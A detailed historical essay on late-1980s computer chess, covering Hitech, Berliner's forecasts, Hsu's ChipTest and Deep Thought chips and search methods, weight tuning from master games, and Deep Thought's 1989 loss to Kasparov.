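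Hitech then became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in a match. From 22 to 25 September 1988 it played four games in New York against Arnold Denker, a former US champion. Berliner's *Hitech Defeats Denker in AGS Challenge Match* gives their ratings as 2407 and 2410, so the expected result was two points each. Hitech won by 3.5 to 0.5. Denker drew the first game with cautious play, blundered in the second after reaching a drawn position, and blundered again in the third. In the last game he overlooked a move in a bishop sacrifice and resigned after 23 moves.

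Berliner acknowledged that Denker, who was 74, no longer played as actively as when he earned the grandmaster title. Players keep that title for life, so Denker's rating is the better guide to his strength in 1988. The match showed that Hitech could beat a player rated about 2400, which its tournament results had already suggested.

### A champion by 1998

Berliner's first forecast appeared in the same AI Magazine article as the rating of 2405. He began with Greenblatt's Mac Hack, which he rated at about 1440 in 1966 and 1967. Hitech's rating was 965 points higher, 22 years later:

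$$\frac{2405-1440}{22}\approx 44 \text{ points per year}$$

Berliner rounded this to 45 and noted that other analysts had reached the same figure. He wrote that if progress continued at that rate, one could expect a computer world champion by 1998.

Berliner did not say what rating a champion would need, but his forecast is consistent with Kasparov's rating. Ten more years at 45 points a year would raise 2405 to 2855, within the range of 2830 to 2860 that Hsu gave for Kasparov on the US scale in his message to AIList Digest. At that rate, a computer would reach Kasparov's rating between the end of 1997 and the late summer of 1998. Berliner evidently used American ratings for both the machine and the champion. Had he mistakenly used Kasparov's international rating of 2760, he would have arrived at 1996. However, the forecast left no margin, since a machine with the champion's rating would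 only be an even match for him.

The gains behind this average were also uneven. By Berliner's own figures, ratings rose only from Mac Hack's 1440 to about 1600 for the early versions of the Northwestern program in the 1970s. That program then jumped to about 1900 on the Cyber 176 supercomputer, and Belle's circuits added another 300 points. In 1973 Berliner had mistaken a flat stretch for a limit. Now he averaged the flat stretches and the jumps, which was a sounder use of the record, provided that somebody kept building new machines. Hitech alone did not keep up with the trend, gaining only 54 points in the four years after July 1986.

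Berliner did not specify in this forecast how fast the winning machine would have to be. At 77 points per doubling of speed, gaining 450 points would take almost six doublings, or nearly 10 million positions per second. At the Hitech team's own figure of 50 points per doubling, it would take nine, or about 90 million. Better chess knowledge would reduce the speed needed in either case. Berliner mentioned that a single chip could already reach six times Hitech's speed and that new search methods looked very promising, but he did not estimate how many rating points these would add.

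Berliner's caveats were about the strongest human players. He wrote that it was very difficult to predict what beating the champion would take, and that the best players would probably keep finding weaknesses "until most of the chinks in the knowledge armor are eliminated". He also thought a machine would remain inferior to any class of players who could look further ahead than it could, which for Hitech meant players rated 2500 and above. Two months after the Pennsylvania championship, once Hitech had beaten Denker, he told reporters that a computer would be champion within ten years, possibly sooner.

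### "In about three years"

In February 1989 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, attributed a much shorter-term forecast to Berliner. In *'Deep Thought' in chess*, Rocks wrote that Berliner, "who heads the Deep Thought project", had confidently predicted a successor stronger than Kasparov within three years. Rocks's source was almost certainly an article in the British magazine *The Spectator*, which he also recommended.

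That article is *The Pentagon Plays Chess* (Lawson 1989), published on 28 January. Dominic Lawson, the magazine's deputy editor, had arranged a game against Deep Thought by telephone. He wrote that Berliner had warned him before the game that in about three years "his team" would have produced a "son of Deep Thought" stronger than Kasparov. Lawson quotes Berliner directly only on the consequence, which Berliner thought a pity just when chess players were beginning to make a decent living. The magazine's chess column, *Deep thoughts* (Keene 1989), dates the game to December 1988, so the conversation probably took place that month, and three years from then would be the end of 1991.

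Lawson was also the source of the mistake about Berliner's role, and he wrongly called Berliner the head of the computer science department. Berliner was a principal research scientist and led Hitech. Hsu's message lists the Deep Thought team as Thomas Anantharaman, Mike Browne, Murray Campbell, Andreas Nowatzyk and himself, with four advisers, none of them Berliner. In *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize* (1989), Berliner himself called the machine the creation of a team of students.

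The five students complained to *The Spectator* about other errors. In their letter, *Deep thought*, Anantharaman, Browne and colleagues denied that the Pentagon had paid for the whole project and that the work had any use in battlefield navigation. They did not mention Berliner or his forecast. The forecast therefore rests on one journalist's paraphrase, and the words "his team" cannot be quite right. In March, Keene's *Computer slayer* (1989) gave Berliner's prediction as "within four years". Keene may have been repeating the same remark at second hand, since he wrote for the same magazine and had analysed Lawson's game, or Berliner may have given more than one figure.

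Between the two forecasts, Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen and shared first place in a strong tournament in California. Berliner already knew the machine well. It had finished ahead of Hitech in a masters' tournament in May 1988, and his AI Magazine article had mentioned the speed of the new chips. But in the summer he had not yet seen a computer compete on equal terms in a field of grandmasters.

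Neither Lawson nor Keene reports Berliner's reasoning, but applying the old method to Deep Thought's rating gives nearly the same answer. Hsu put Deep Thought's performance rating over 25 consecutive games at about 2660, compared with 2440 for Hitech over its 48. Deep Thought was then 170 to 200 points below Kasparov. At 45 points per year, the gap would close in about four years, as in Keene's version. Closing it in three would take 57 to 67 points per year, a modest acceleration for a team whose machine had just overtaken Hitech by some 200 points.

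The new starting point was much less reliable than the old one. A performance rating from 25 games has a typical error of about 70 points, which at 45 points per year shifts the date by a year and a half in either direction. The win over Larsen also had not removed the weaknesses Berliner had warned about in the summer.

Lawson, a former county player with an estimated strength of around 2250, had not played a tournament game for ten years when he faced Deep Thought. David Levy, an international master who had spent years beating computers, advised him to "do nothing, but do it very well". Lawson kept the position quiet, Deep Thought made a series of poor strategic moves, and by move 32 Lawson had a winning position. He then ran short of time, made several mistakes and lost. Afterwards Levy said he would gladly bet Berliner £100,000 that no machine of Berliner's would beat the world champion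 within three years.

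## ChipTest and Deep Thought: a move generator on one chip

Deep Thought grew out of a disagreement about Hitech. In 1985 Feng-hsiung Hsu, an electrical engineer by training, was a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon considering a thesis on a printer chip for Chinese characters. Berliner's group already had its 64 move-generating chips working and asked him to help put the evaluation function into hardware too. Hsu recounts this in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005).

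The group wanted to divide the evaluation among 64 chips, as it had divided the move generator. But a score is a sum over the whole board, so the machine would have to collect and add 64 partial results, and sending signals between chips was slow. Hsu concluded that separate, faster chips would have to do the adding, which the group did not want to hear. He then reread the description of Belle and began to doubt that its move generator needed more than one chip. He wrote to Berliner that using 64 chips was the wrong approach and offered to build a single-chip version. Berliner was furious and felt that Hsu had been wasting his time. Hsu's adviser, H. T. Kung, told him that he had just annoyed somebody in the department and had better write his idea down. While writing the report, Hsu became convinced that the chip would work, and after a month's holiday in Taiwan he decided to build it.

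He had not always thought that such a machine could beat the world champion. As new students, he and his friends had read Thompson's measurements and worked out what they implied. They put Belle about 800 points below the champion, which at 200 points per ply meant four more plies, or roughly a thousand times Belle's speed. On paper such a machine might win the title, yet none of them believed that it would. (By the ratings Hsu gave in 1988, a machine at master level was only about 650 points behind Kasparov, and the same calculation would have asked for roughly 300 times Belle's speed.)

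### Making Belle's design fit

Hsu gave himself six months, because he understood that Thompson and Condon had built Belle in that time. Hsu and colleagues report that he spent the six months on design, simulation and layout, then waited four more for the first working copies. The chips came from MOSIS, a DARPA-funded broker that arranged chip production for universities. The smallest features its process could make were three microns, which was coarse even then, and Hsu had to fit 35,925 transistors into the space available. *A two-million moves/s CMOS single-chip chess move generator* (Hsu, 1987) gives the chip's size as 6.8 by 6.9 millimetres and its power consumption as less than half a watt.

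The chip kept Belle's electronic chessboard of 64 squares, which first finds the most valuable piece to capture and then the least valuable piece to capture it with. The obstacle to fitting this design on one chip was the disable stack, the memory in which Belle recorded the moves it had already tried. The stack had 64 layers, each with two bits per square, for a total of 8,192 bits. At six transistors per bit, the usual number for static memory, it alone would have needed about 49,000 transistors, more than Hsu's whole chip had.

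He removed it by recomputing the mask each time from the last move searched. This is possible because the generator always produces moves in the same order and breaks ties by a fixed order of squares. Someone calling names from an alphabetical list likewise needs to remember only the last name called.

In the position used earlier to explain Belle, White can take the queen on d5 with a pawn, a knight or a rook, and the bishop on b5 with the knight. Suppose the last move searched was knight takes queen. The queen is still the current victim, but any pawn that could take it has already been tried, and so has any knight on a square earlier in the fixed order. The circuit therefore switches off the pawns, those knights and the knight on c3, and the next cycle finds the rook. If the last move was knight takes bishop, the chip can determine from that move that queens and rooks are finished as victims,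 and that it should look for another attacker of the bishop before going on to lesser pieces.

The search already stores the last move so that it can take it back, so the chip needs no extra record. Hsu estimated that the new circuit needed about 20 transistors per square, or some 1,300 for the board. In software, a programmer would normally look up the mask, because that is faster than recomputing it. In hardware, Hsu explains, the stack needs decoding circuits anyway, and a modified decoder is about as fast as those circuits and takes up less room than the decoders and memory together. With this and other refinements, he made the design two to three times smaller, and it just fitted into a 40-pin package.

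The finished chip could generate up to two million moves per second, ten times as many as Hitech's 64 chips. A chess machine using it would examine fewer positions per second than that, because it would also have to make each move, score positions and decide what to search next. Hsu planned the chip as the first of a pair that would form a complete chess computer, which he expected to be about ten times faster than the chess programs on the fastest supercomputers.

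### Seven weeks to build ChipTest

The first program to use Hsu's chip was a simple chess program that Thomas Anantharaman, a student in the university's speech-recognition group, had written for a workstation. When he replaced its move-generating routine with the chip, the program became five or six times faster and reached 50,000 positions per second. This was only a fortieth of the chip's peak rate, because the workstation still did everything else one step at a time.

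The 1986 North American computer championship was seven weeks away when the two students decided, "as a lark", to enter. They recruited Andreas Nowatzyk and Murray Campbell. Campbell, who had played competitive chess, was to improve the evaluation function. Hsu set out to turn his chip tester into a simple search engine that could run through positions without waiting for the workstation at every step.

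To finish in time, he left two rules of chess out of the engine: castling, and the draw that a player can claim when a position occurs for the third time. Both depend on earlier moves, which the array of 64 squares does not store. A player may not castle if the king or the rook has already moved, and detecting a repetition requires comparing the position with earlier ones.

The host workstation made up for the omission by searching the first few plies in software, with all the rules, and passing the resulting positions to the engine for the remaining plies. The software was slower than the engine but handled very few positions. If the tree grows sixfold with each ply, the first five plies of a nine-ply search contain fewer than one position in a thousand. ChipTest could still overlook a castling move or a repetition deep in a line, but it would take it into account once it came within the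 plies the host searched. This division of labour also let the team try out complicated search methods in the host's software without slowing or redesigning the circuits, an advantage that became important later.

The students had no budget for ChipTest and collected parts from other projects. They valued the components at about $500, or $1,000 including an estimate for the DARPA-funded chips. Both the engine and the software had bugs when the championship began, and according to Hsu the machine was still searching only about 50,000 positions per second, but it won half the points.

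### Singular extensions

At that championship Hsu noticed two other programs playing into a line in which almost every move was forced. Neither had searched to the end of the line, so the one that came out of it with the better position was lucky. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Singular Extensions* identifies the programs as Bebe and Lachex. Hsu proposed searching further wherever a player has only one good move.

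The program can recognise such a move from the scores alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that White's best move scores +0.3 pawns after a search to the normal depth. The program then tests the other moves against a lower bound of −0.2, half a pawn below the best score. If another move reaches −0.2, White has a reasonable alternative and the program does not extend the search. If none does, the best move is singular, and the program searches it again one ply deeper. If the deeper search lowers its score, the program has to compare the moves again.

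This test adds fairly little computation on the main line, where the program has to examine all the moves anyway. It adds more in positions where one move refutes the opponent's play. Alpha-beta pruning would normally stop the search at that move, but the program has to search the remaining moves to find out whether the refutation is the only one. It limits the extra work by searching them less deeply and checking only whether they reach the lowered bound. The program skips the test where every move turns out badly, because no move stands out.

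The program does not extend ordinary recaptures, since a player who has just lost a piece often has only one way to win it back, and extending every such move would enlarge the tree without revealing much. It also keeps a separate table of singular moves, because otherwise a move might count as singular in one round of the search and not in the next, and the score would fluctuate needlessly.

The extensions accumulate along a line. If each of six successive moves is the only good one, the program searches that line six plies deeper while the rest of the tree stays at its normal depth. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a trapped bishop. The defender has several ways to delay the loss at first, then fewer, and finally one, after which the bishop is captured. Singular extensions make the search more likely to reach the capture. This reduces the horizon effect in forced lines, though a defender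 with two equally good delaying moves at each turn can still push the loss beyond the search depth.

In one game, the method let the machine announce mate within 19 moves, which astonished a master. Such a mate takes up to 37 plies, about four times the depth of the machine's regular search.

Anantharaman programmed the extensions alone because nobody else understood the code he had written for the host. Meanwhile, Hsu finished the microcode that controlled the engine. At the 1987 North American championship, ChipTest searched 400,000 to 500,000 positions per second according to the team's 1990 account, though Hsu later recalled 300,000 to 400,000. It won every game, including one against Cray Blitz, the reigning world computer champion.

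Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu (1988) wrote that there was evidence for singular extensions as the major factor in ChipTest's wins, although most people credit its speed. They stressed that the technique needed no chess knowledge and added little work to the ordinary search. Their claim is hard to check against the tournament results. Cray Blitz examined about 100,000 positions per second and ChipTest four or five times as many, a difference worth about 150 to 180 rating points on Belle's scale. A player with that advantage should score 70 to 75 percent. ChipTest did better by winning every game, but that could also happen by luck over the few rounds of a computer championship.

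Later experience with the method was mixed. In some programs it found tactics sooner, but the extra searches slowed the program enough to cancel out the benefit over many games. A fast machine with a simple evaluation function may have had more to gain from it. The method survived in modern chess software, and the Chessprogramming wiki dates its use in Stockfish from 2009.

### Deep Thought and its four evaluation circuits

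The victory persuaded Kung to give the students about $5,000 for a new machine. Hsu named it Deep Thought, after the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that calculates the answer to life, the universe and everything.

The basic Deep Thought had 250 chips on one circuit board, including two chess processors with the same move generator as ChipTest. The processors were hardly faster than ChipTest's, but better control of the search made them about 30 percent more efficient. From August 1988 the machine examined 750,000 positions per second. In 1987 Hsu had forecast a tenfold lead over supercomputer programs. The machines he built were four to eight times as fast as Cray Blitz had been in 1986, so his forecast was somewhat high.

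ChipTest had only one circuit for evaluation, which scored each piece for the square it stood on, its mobility and similar factors. Deep Thought kept this circuit and added three:

| Circuit | What it scored |
|---|---|
| Piece placement | Central position, mobility and other features of single pieces |
| Pawn structure | Pawns that support each other, control the centre or protect the king |
| Passed pawns | Pawns that no enemy pawn can stop from advancing to become queens |
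| File structure | Arrangements of pawns and rooks on the same file |

The circuits looked up most of these scores in tables. Before each search, the host filled the tables with values suited to the position on the board, much as Hitech's oracle chose its weights. The tables could hold the results of complicated calculations, so the engine needed only one quick lookup for each position. But filling them took time, which made Deep Thought less effective in fast games.

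These machines were cheap partly because of the chip and partly because of the way the students worked. Belle examined 160,000 positions per second with $17,000 of parts. ChipTest examined about 450,000 with $1,000 of parts, which is nearly 50 times as much speed per dollar. The comparison leaves out the workstation and several years of work by graduate students. The students had thesis advisers in the department but no official sponsor and no direct faculty supervision. DARPA had also paid for a service that could turn a student's drawing into a working chip, and a private customer without that service would have paid much more.

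### Learning the weights from grandmasters

Deep Thought's evaluation function had about 120 adjustable parameters, such as the value of a bishop or the bonus for a rook on an open file. Programmers usually set such parameters by hand and changed them when the program played badly. The students were not strong enough players to rely on their own judgement. They also had to avoid any suspicion of borrowing chess knowledge from Hitech, the university's officially funded chess project. So they collected 900 master games and looked for the parameter values that would make Deep Thought choose the masters' moves as often as possible.

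They used two methods. The first, hill climbing, changes one parameter at a time. The program searches every position in the collection to a depth of five or six plies and counts how often its move matches the master's. Then it adjusts the parameter and repeats the search. If the number of matches rises, it keeps adjusting in the same direction. Otherwise, it tries the opposite direction. The team estimated that tuning all the parameters this way would take years, so they reserved it for a few difficult cases.

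Nowatzyk's method adjusted all of them together in a few days. It relies on the evaluation function being a weighted sum:

$$E(P) = \sum_i a_i f_i(P)$$

Here $f_i(P)$ measures a feature of position $P$, such as the difference in the number of pawns, and $a_i$ is its weight. Nobody knows the true value of most chess positions, but a master's choice gives some information about their relative values. The position after the master's move, $P_0$, is probably better than the position $P_j$ after a move the master rejected. The difference between their scores is

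$$E(P_0) - E(P_j) = \sum_i a_i\,[f_i(P_0) - f_i(P_j)]$$

Suppose a master puts a rook on an open file instead of advancing a centre pawn, and the two resulting positions differ only in these features. If the current weights are 0.10 for the rook and 0.25 for the pawn, the program scores the master's move 0.15 lower than the alternative. To make the master's move score higher, Nowatzyk's method would raise the rook's weight, lower the pawn's, or both. One move is weak evidence, since the master may have had another reason for it. But if each game supplies 30 positions with about 38 legal moves each, 900 games give roughly a million such comparisons.

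The method then finds the weights that minimise the sum of the squared errors across all of them. Every difference is linear in the weights, so this gives one linear equation per weight, and a computer can solve the equations together. Nowatzyk first ran short searches from the positions he was comparing, so that unfinished exchanges of pieces would not distort the scores. In tuning mode the evaluation function returned its list of features instead of a single number, so he could try new weights without repeating the searches. He also discarded comparisons in which the score changed by more than half a pawn, because tactics had probably decided those moves.

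Agreement with masters was an imperfect goal. The first versions matched more of the masters' moves but did not make Deep Thought play much better. The fit also tended to push the scores of good and bad moves closer together, so Nowatzyk added a correction to keep them apart. He usually got the best weights after 10 to 15 rounds of fitting, although the number of matches kept rising after that. Some parameters came up so rarely in the games that the method could easily set them wrongly.

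Hsu and colleagues judged the tuned function to be no worse than the hand-tuned ones in Hitech and Cray Blitz, after a few months of work by students. They thought it was still behind those of the best commercial programs, which companies had spent many years developing. They believed that theirs was the only major program to tune itself automatically, but the Chessprogramming wiki's *Automated Tuning* traces the adjustment of weights to match experts' moves back to Thomas Nitsche in 1982. It also reports that Jonathan Schaeffer and Paul Lu tried Deep Thought's approach on their draughts program Chinook in 1990 and got nothing as good as their hand-tuned weights. Anantharaman later used a software version of Deep Thought to develop further algorithms for matching masters' moves.

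### Long Beach and the Larsen game

Deep Thought played its first tournament against people over the Memorial Day weekend of May 1988 in Pittsburgh. It finished second with a performance rating of 2551, then the highest by any computer, and ChipTest also performed above 2500. At the US Open that summer it played Igor Ivanov, who had easily beaten Hitech. Ivanov read a magazine during the early moves, put it down around move 19 and resigned ten moves later. Hsu called Deep Thought a "sneak attack on the chess world", because the only chess machine most players knew was Hitech.

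In January 1988 a journalist in Paris asked Kasparov whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. He answered "No way" and offered advice to any grandmaster who had trouble with computers. Ten months later, over the Thanksgiving weekend, Deep Thought played in the Software Toolworks Championship in Long Beach, California. The field included the former world champion Mikhail Tal and several other grandmasters. In the third round Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title with an international rating of 2560.

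Larsen was the first grandmaster to lose to a computer in a regular tournament. Hitech had beaten Arnold Denker two months earlier, but in an arranged match, and Denker's international rating was at least about 150 points lower than Larsen's. Deep Thought won five other games, drew one and lost one. It scored 6.5 out of 8 and shared first place with the grandmaster Anthony Miles, who took the whole $10,000 first prize because machines could not win money. Deep Thought's performance rating was 2745 on the US scale, although eight games give only a rough measure.

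By the middle of December, Deep Thought had played 42 rated games. In a message to AIList Digest, Hsu reported a performance of about 2660 USCF over 25 consecutive games, enough for the $10,000 Fredkin Intermediate Prize. Deep Thought had five wins and two draws against international masters, and one win and two losses against grandmasters. It lost to one of the grandmasters, Lev Alburt, because a bug made it throw away a draw by repetition.

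Deep Thought's longer record largely supports the result of its 25-game prize run. Those games, from a total of 42, could have overstated its strength, since a team can claim a prize after a good spell. By the summer of 1990 the machine had scored 50 percent in ten tournament games against grandmasters and 86 percent in 14 against international masters. Its official US rating was 2552, in the lower half of the grandmaster range, and its performance rating in games since August 1988 was still above 2600.

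Speed accounts for less than half of the machine's lead over Belle. Searching 4.7 times as fast should add about 170 points to Belle's rating of roughly 2200, bringing it to around 2370, well short of the machine's 2600. Singular extensions and the new evaluation circuits probably supplied much of the rest, and the machine may have gained some of its early points because opponents like Ivanov did not yet take it seriously.

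## The 1989 loss to Kasparov and the forecast of victory by 1992

At the end of May 1989, Deep Thought won all five of its games at the world computer championship in Edmonton, Canada, where 24 teams from nine countries competed, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Forty-three computer scientists and strong chess players who attended predicted the year in which a program would be able to defeat the human world champion. David Levy and Monroe Newborn published the predictions in their book *How Computers Play Chess* (1991), and Jay Whitley summarised them in a newsgroup discussion, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993).

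The answers that gave a year averaged 2005, and Whitley put the median at about 2000. Hsu said 1994. Larry Kaufman, an international master, said 1995, and Robert Hyatt, whose Cray Blitz ran on a supercomputer, said 2000. Levy said 2014, and David Cahlander, of the computer maker Control Data, said never. Whitley quotes no answer from Campbell, Berliner or Thompson. The average leaves out answers of "never", so it somewhat understates the group's doubts.

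Levy's 1989 answer is odd because it was 20 years later than the date he had calculated in 1986. He had plotted the performance ratings of chess programs from 1967 to 1985 and extended the line, which reached the champion's level in 1994. He had spent much of his career beating computers, and presumably thought the remaining progress would be much harder than the graph suggested. In December 1989 he played Deep Thought and lost all four games, according to the newsgroup chronology in Chess for All Ages' *Deep Thought/Blue in the Early 1990s* (2015).

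The question did not specify whether the program had to win a single game or a match. Hyatt later said that he and the others had assumed a match, and that he would expect several programs to win at least one game out of 20 against Kasparov. One participant in the 1993 discussion guessed 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match. In the June 1989 draft of *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, thought it plausible that programs could beat the champion under normal match conditions within ten years, probably with special chess hardware (McCarthy, 1989).

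By March 1993, Hyatt had moved his forecast to between 2010 and 2020. For a couple of years he had been puzzling over isolated passed pawns. Such a pawn can't be stopped by enemy pawns or protected by friendly ones, so it sometimes wins the game and sometimes is lost. In a recent tournament, his program had created one from a solid position and scored it as a large advantage. The program then tied up its pieces defending the pawn and was lucky to draw. Judging the pawn by search alone would have required looking far enough ahead for both sides to regroup all their pieces.

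Although Hyatt had spent years making chess programs run on the fastest computers available, he concluded that the obstacle was their limited chess knowledge. He doubted that IBM's next machine would reach 14 plies. If it did, he expected its tactics to be nearly overwhelming, but he believed that Kasparov and Karpov could survive them and then exploit the program's crude general rules.

### Why Hsu expected a short wait

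Hsu's date was six years earlier than the median, and he already had a design in mind. At a workshop in Orlando in late 1988, he argued that a single chip could search 3 million positions per second and that a thousand processors could run 300 times as fast as one. Multiplying the two figures gives 900 million positions per second, about 1,200 times Deep Thought's speed.

A thousand processors bring only a 300-fold gain because alpha-beta pruning depends on earlier results. In the earlier example, a single processor uses move A's score of +1 to abandon moves B and C early. If three processors start on the three moves together, those working on B and C don't have that score yet, so they examine replies that a single processor would have skipped. Some processors also sit idle while others finish.

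According to Marsland's *Workshop report on "New Technologies for Chess"*, Hsu pointed out that Belle had reached master level at 160,000 positions per second and Deep Thought had met the grandmaster standard at 700,000. He asked how much more it could possibly take to beat the world champion. The comparison overstated the effect of speed, which accounted for less than half of Deep Thought's lead over Belle.

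Hsu told the workshop that, besides more speed, the machines needed better opening preparation, a better-tuned evaluation function, and more skill in steering games into won endgames. But his plan was based mainly on a calculation about chips, which he had made almost a year before Deep Thought met Kasparov.

### Two games in New York

Kasparov played Deep Thought on Sunday 22 October 1989 at the New York Academy of Art, before about a hundred spectators and for a fee of $10,000. The machine stayed in Pittsburgh and sent its moves over a telephone line, while Hsu entered Kasparov's in New York. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) describes the two-game match as fast play. *It's Mind Over Matter, 2-0* (Sports Illustrated, 1989) reports that the first game took two and a half hours for 52 moves. The players averaged about a minute and a half per move, half the usual time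 in a serious tournament.

The magazine gave Deep Thought's rating as 2551 on the American scale and Kasparov's as 2795 on the international scale, a difference of 244 points. Converting Deep Thought's rating to the international scale lowers it by 70 to 100 points, which widens the gap to about 315 to 345 points. The team later put the gap at roughly 350.

Press reports also gave the wrong speed. Sports Illustrated wrote 720,000 moves per second and The Harvard Crimson 700,000. These figures fit the ordinary Deep Thought, which had two processors. Kasparov faced an experimental version with six, and Hsu and colleagues put its speed at more than two million positions per second. On Belle's scale, the extra speed should have been worth about 110 rating points if the new software worked.

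Kasparov prepared by studying 50 of Deep Thought's best games. Keene wrote in *Deep end*, a chess column published just after the match, that Kasparov soon found that the machine coped poorly with slow positional pressure and tended to go wrong in openings outside its usual repertoire. Kasparov exploited each weakness in a separate game. He explained afterwards that he had played quietly as Black and tried to crush the machine in the opening as White.

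Deep Thought played White in the first game and reached a fairly good position from the opening, according to Peter Jansen's comments in Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Thought 1989*. It then let Kasparov exchange the light-squared bishops, which Keene considered a mistake because Black's pieces gradually took control of the light squares. After 18 moves the machine's evaluation still favoured White. After 27 moves it showed an equal position, although Keene thought White was already lost because its pieces had nothing active to do. Two moves later the machine put its king in the corner, and on the next move it brought the king back.

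Kasparov meanwhile moved his pieces to their best squares and only then advanced his pawns against the white king. Deep Thought's score did not show serious trouble until move 40, and Hsu resigned for it after move 52. To detect the trouble at move 27, the machine would have had to search 26 plies deeper, which no conceivable increase in speed could have made possible. An evaluation function that accounted for White's passivity might have revealed the trouble without any extra search.

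The second game ended much sooner. Kasparov opened with the Queen's Gambit, and Keene thought Deep Thought's third move was already suspect. Deep Thought used five of its first ten moves on the same knight, which Kasparov then captured. Only one of its other pieces, a bishop, had left its starting square by then. Keene called its ninth move "an insane attempt to grab material", because Deep Thought was trying to win pawns while its king was still in the centre.

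Deep Thought lost this game through tactics, the part of chess where a fast machine should have been strongest. Kasparov brought his queen into the middle of the board at move 10 and attacked. On move 16 he gave up a knight to draw Deep Thought's queen onto a square where a bishop check would win it, and he captured the queen two moves later. Deep Thought had two pieces and two pawns in return, which Jansen thought did not look too bad at first, but Kasparov won easily. Hsu's team resigned after move 37.

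Kasparov called the machine's thinking "too straight and too primitive", but predicted that computers would beat strong grandmasters within two or three years. Keene reported him as predicting only that Deep Thought would approach grandmaster level, and thought even that was optimistic unless its strategy improved hugely. He also expected opponents to prepare better against the machine as more of its games circulated. Deep Thought's even score against grandmasters by the following summer shows that Keene had underestimated it.

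### Bugs and preparation

Hsu and colleagues wrote that the defeat was not unexpected but Deep Thought's play had been rather disappointing. In the February 1990 newsgroup report *Karpov-DT Match, Face to Screen*, Hsu (1990) had given serious software bugs in the six-processor version that played Kasparov as one reason. The team had since fixed some of them, and more had turned up. Searching on several processors requires complicated software, and the version Kasparov beat was still experimental.

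Neither Hsu's report nor the later article identifies a move in the match that a bug caused. The bugs may have contributed to the loss of the second game, where Deep Thought missed tactics that a two-million-position search might have found. They explain the first loss less convincingly, because Deep Thought misjudged the position for more than ten moves in a row, as one would expect if its evaluation function lacked the relevant knowledge.

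The score does little to separate these explanations. A player rated 350 points below the opponent should score about 12 percent and, if there are no draws, will lose both games of a two-game match nearly 80 percent of the time. Kasparov's 2–0 win was therefore likely even if he had not prepared and the machine had played at its normal level.

In February 1990, the team played an exhibition game against Anatoly Karpov, the former world champion, at Harvard University, with one hour for each player. Because of the bugs, the team used the old two-processor machine, which had less than half the speed of the version that lost to Kasparov. Hsu fully expected to lose, and predicted that he would resign a clearly lost endgame between moves 40 and 60.

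Deep Thought came much closer than that. Its position was still a theoretical draw after 46 moves. On its next move it could have drawn by giving up a pawn, but it kept the pawn because its evaluation showed it ahead. Four moves later it made the losing mistake, and Hsu resigned at move 65. Karpov had less than a minute left on his clock, while the machine had about 20 minutes. Hsu and colleagues thought that a stable six-processor version would have been fast enough to avoid the blunder.

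Hsu noted that Karpov was not as well prepared as Kasparov had been. Deep Thought also played the Caro-Kann Defence, which it had used only three times before, in games that had not circulated widely. Karpov may also have played worse because of fatigue. His side said he had gone 24 hours without sleep on the journey. One game is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the idea that Kasparov's study of the machine had mattered more than the machine's extra processors.

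### A billion positions per second

Within about ten days of Kasparov's victory, during his visit to Harvard, an IBM representative announced that some of the Deep Thought team would build the company a machine that could examine a billion moves per second and challenge him. The chronology in Chess for All Ages includes a newsgroup report of the announcement. Kasparov answered that computers did not yet threaten the world champion, and that when they became strong enough to worry him, he would take the time to find a way of dealing with them.

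Hsu, Anantharaman, Campbell and Nowatzyk published the plan in *Scientific American* in October 1990. They expected the machine to play its first game in 1992. Their figures for the chip's speed and the gain from a thousand chips were the same ones Hsu had presented in Orlando before the match. They predicted a search depth of 14 or 15 plies in most positions and 30 to 60 in forcing lines.

It also predicted that the new machine would play at a level of about 3400 if the relation between speed and strength continued to hold. That was 800 points above Deep Thought, whose recent performance rating was a little over 2600, and 500 above Kasparov's record rating. The 500-point gap implies a rating of 2900 for Kasparov, which shows that the paper used the American scale for both players this time.

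The article does not show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. At six times the speed and 200 rating points per ply, a thousandfold increase gives:

$$\frac{\log 1000}{\log 6} \approx 3.86 \text{ plies}, \qquad 3.86 \times 200 \approx 770 \text{ points}$$

Adding 770 to 2600 gives 3370, which rounds to 3400. The full increase from 750,000 to a billion is 1,333-fold, which adds 4.0 plies and 800 points, exactly the gain in the article. The four extra plies also fit the predicted search depth, if Deep Thought's regular search reached 10 or 11 plies.

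A thousandfold increase in speed is about ten doublings, so the result depends on the value of each doubling. The lowest estimate below is the one the Hitech team used when comparing speed with chess knowledge.

| Assumed gain per doubling | Gain from a thousandfold increase | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points (Hitech team) | 500 | 3100 |
| 77 points (200 per ply) | 770 | 3370 |
| 100 points (Newborn's rule) | 1,000 | 3600 |

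Even the lowest figure would put the machine 200 points above Kasparov, so the forecast could hold without a precise estimate of the gain per ply. It still depended on the gains continuing at depths where nobody had measured them. Thompson's experiments with Belle had stopped at nine plies. Deep Thought's results supported the rule for perhaps one or two plies more, and the new machine would search about four plies beyond that.

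Hsu and colleagues were more cautious in their conclusion than in their rating estimate. They believed that speed alone would let the machine seriously challenge the champion, and that with a long list of other planned improvements it would win, "perhaps as soon as 1992". Hsu had taken a similar position that May in his newsgroup argument with Berliner, when he wrote that he believed speed alone was enough but did not think it should be the only emphasis.

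### Kasparov's reply and Nolot's objection

The article also reported Kasparov's reply, from a private communication. He accepted that a machine searching a billion positions per second might defeat ordinary grandmasters, but added, "But not Karpov and me!" He argued that the very best players should be able to prepare to exploit a machine's special weaknesses. He also maintained that human creativity and imagination, his own in particular, must triumph over silicon and wire.

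Kasparov's argument about preparation was the stronger of the two, because he had already done what he described. A rating measures results against a range of opponents, most of whom have not spent weeks looking for one player's faults. A machine could therefore have a higher rating than Kasparov and still lose a match to him. But the team could change the program between matches, so he could not count on finding the same faults again.

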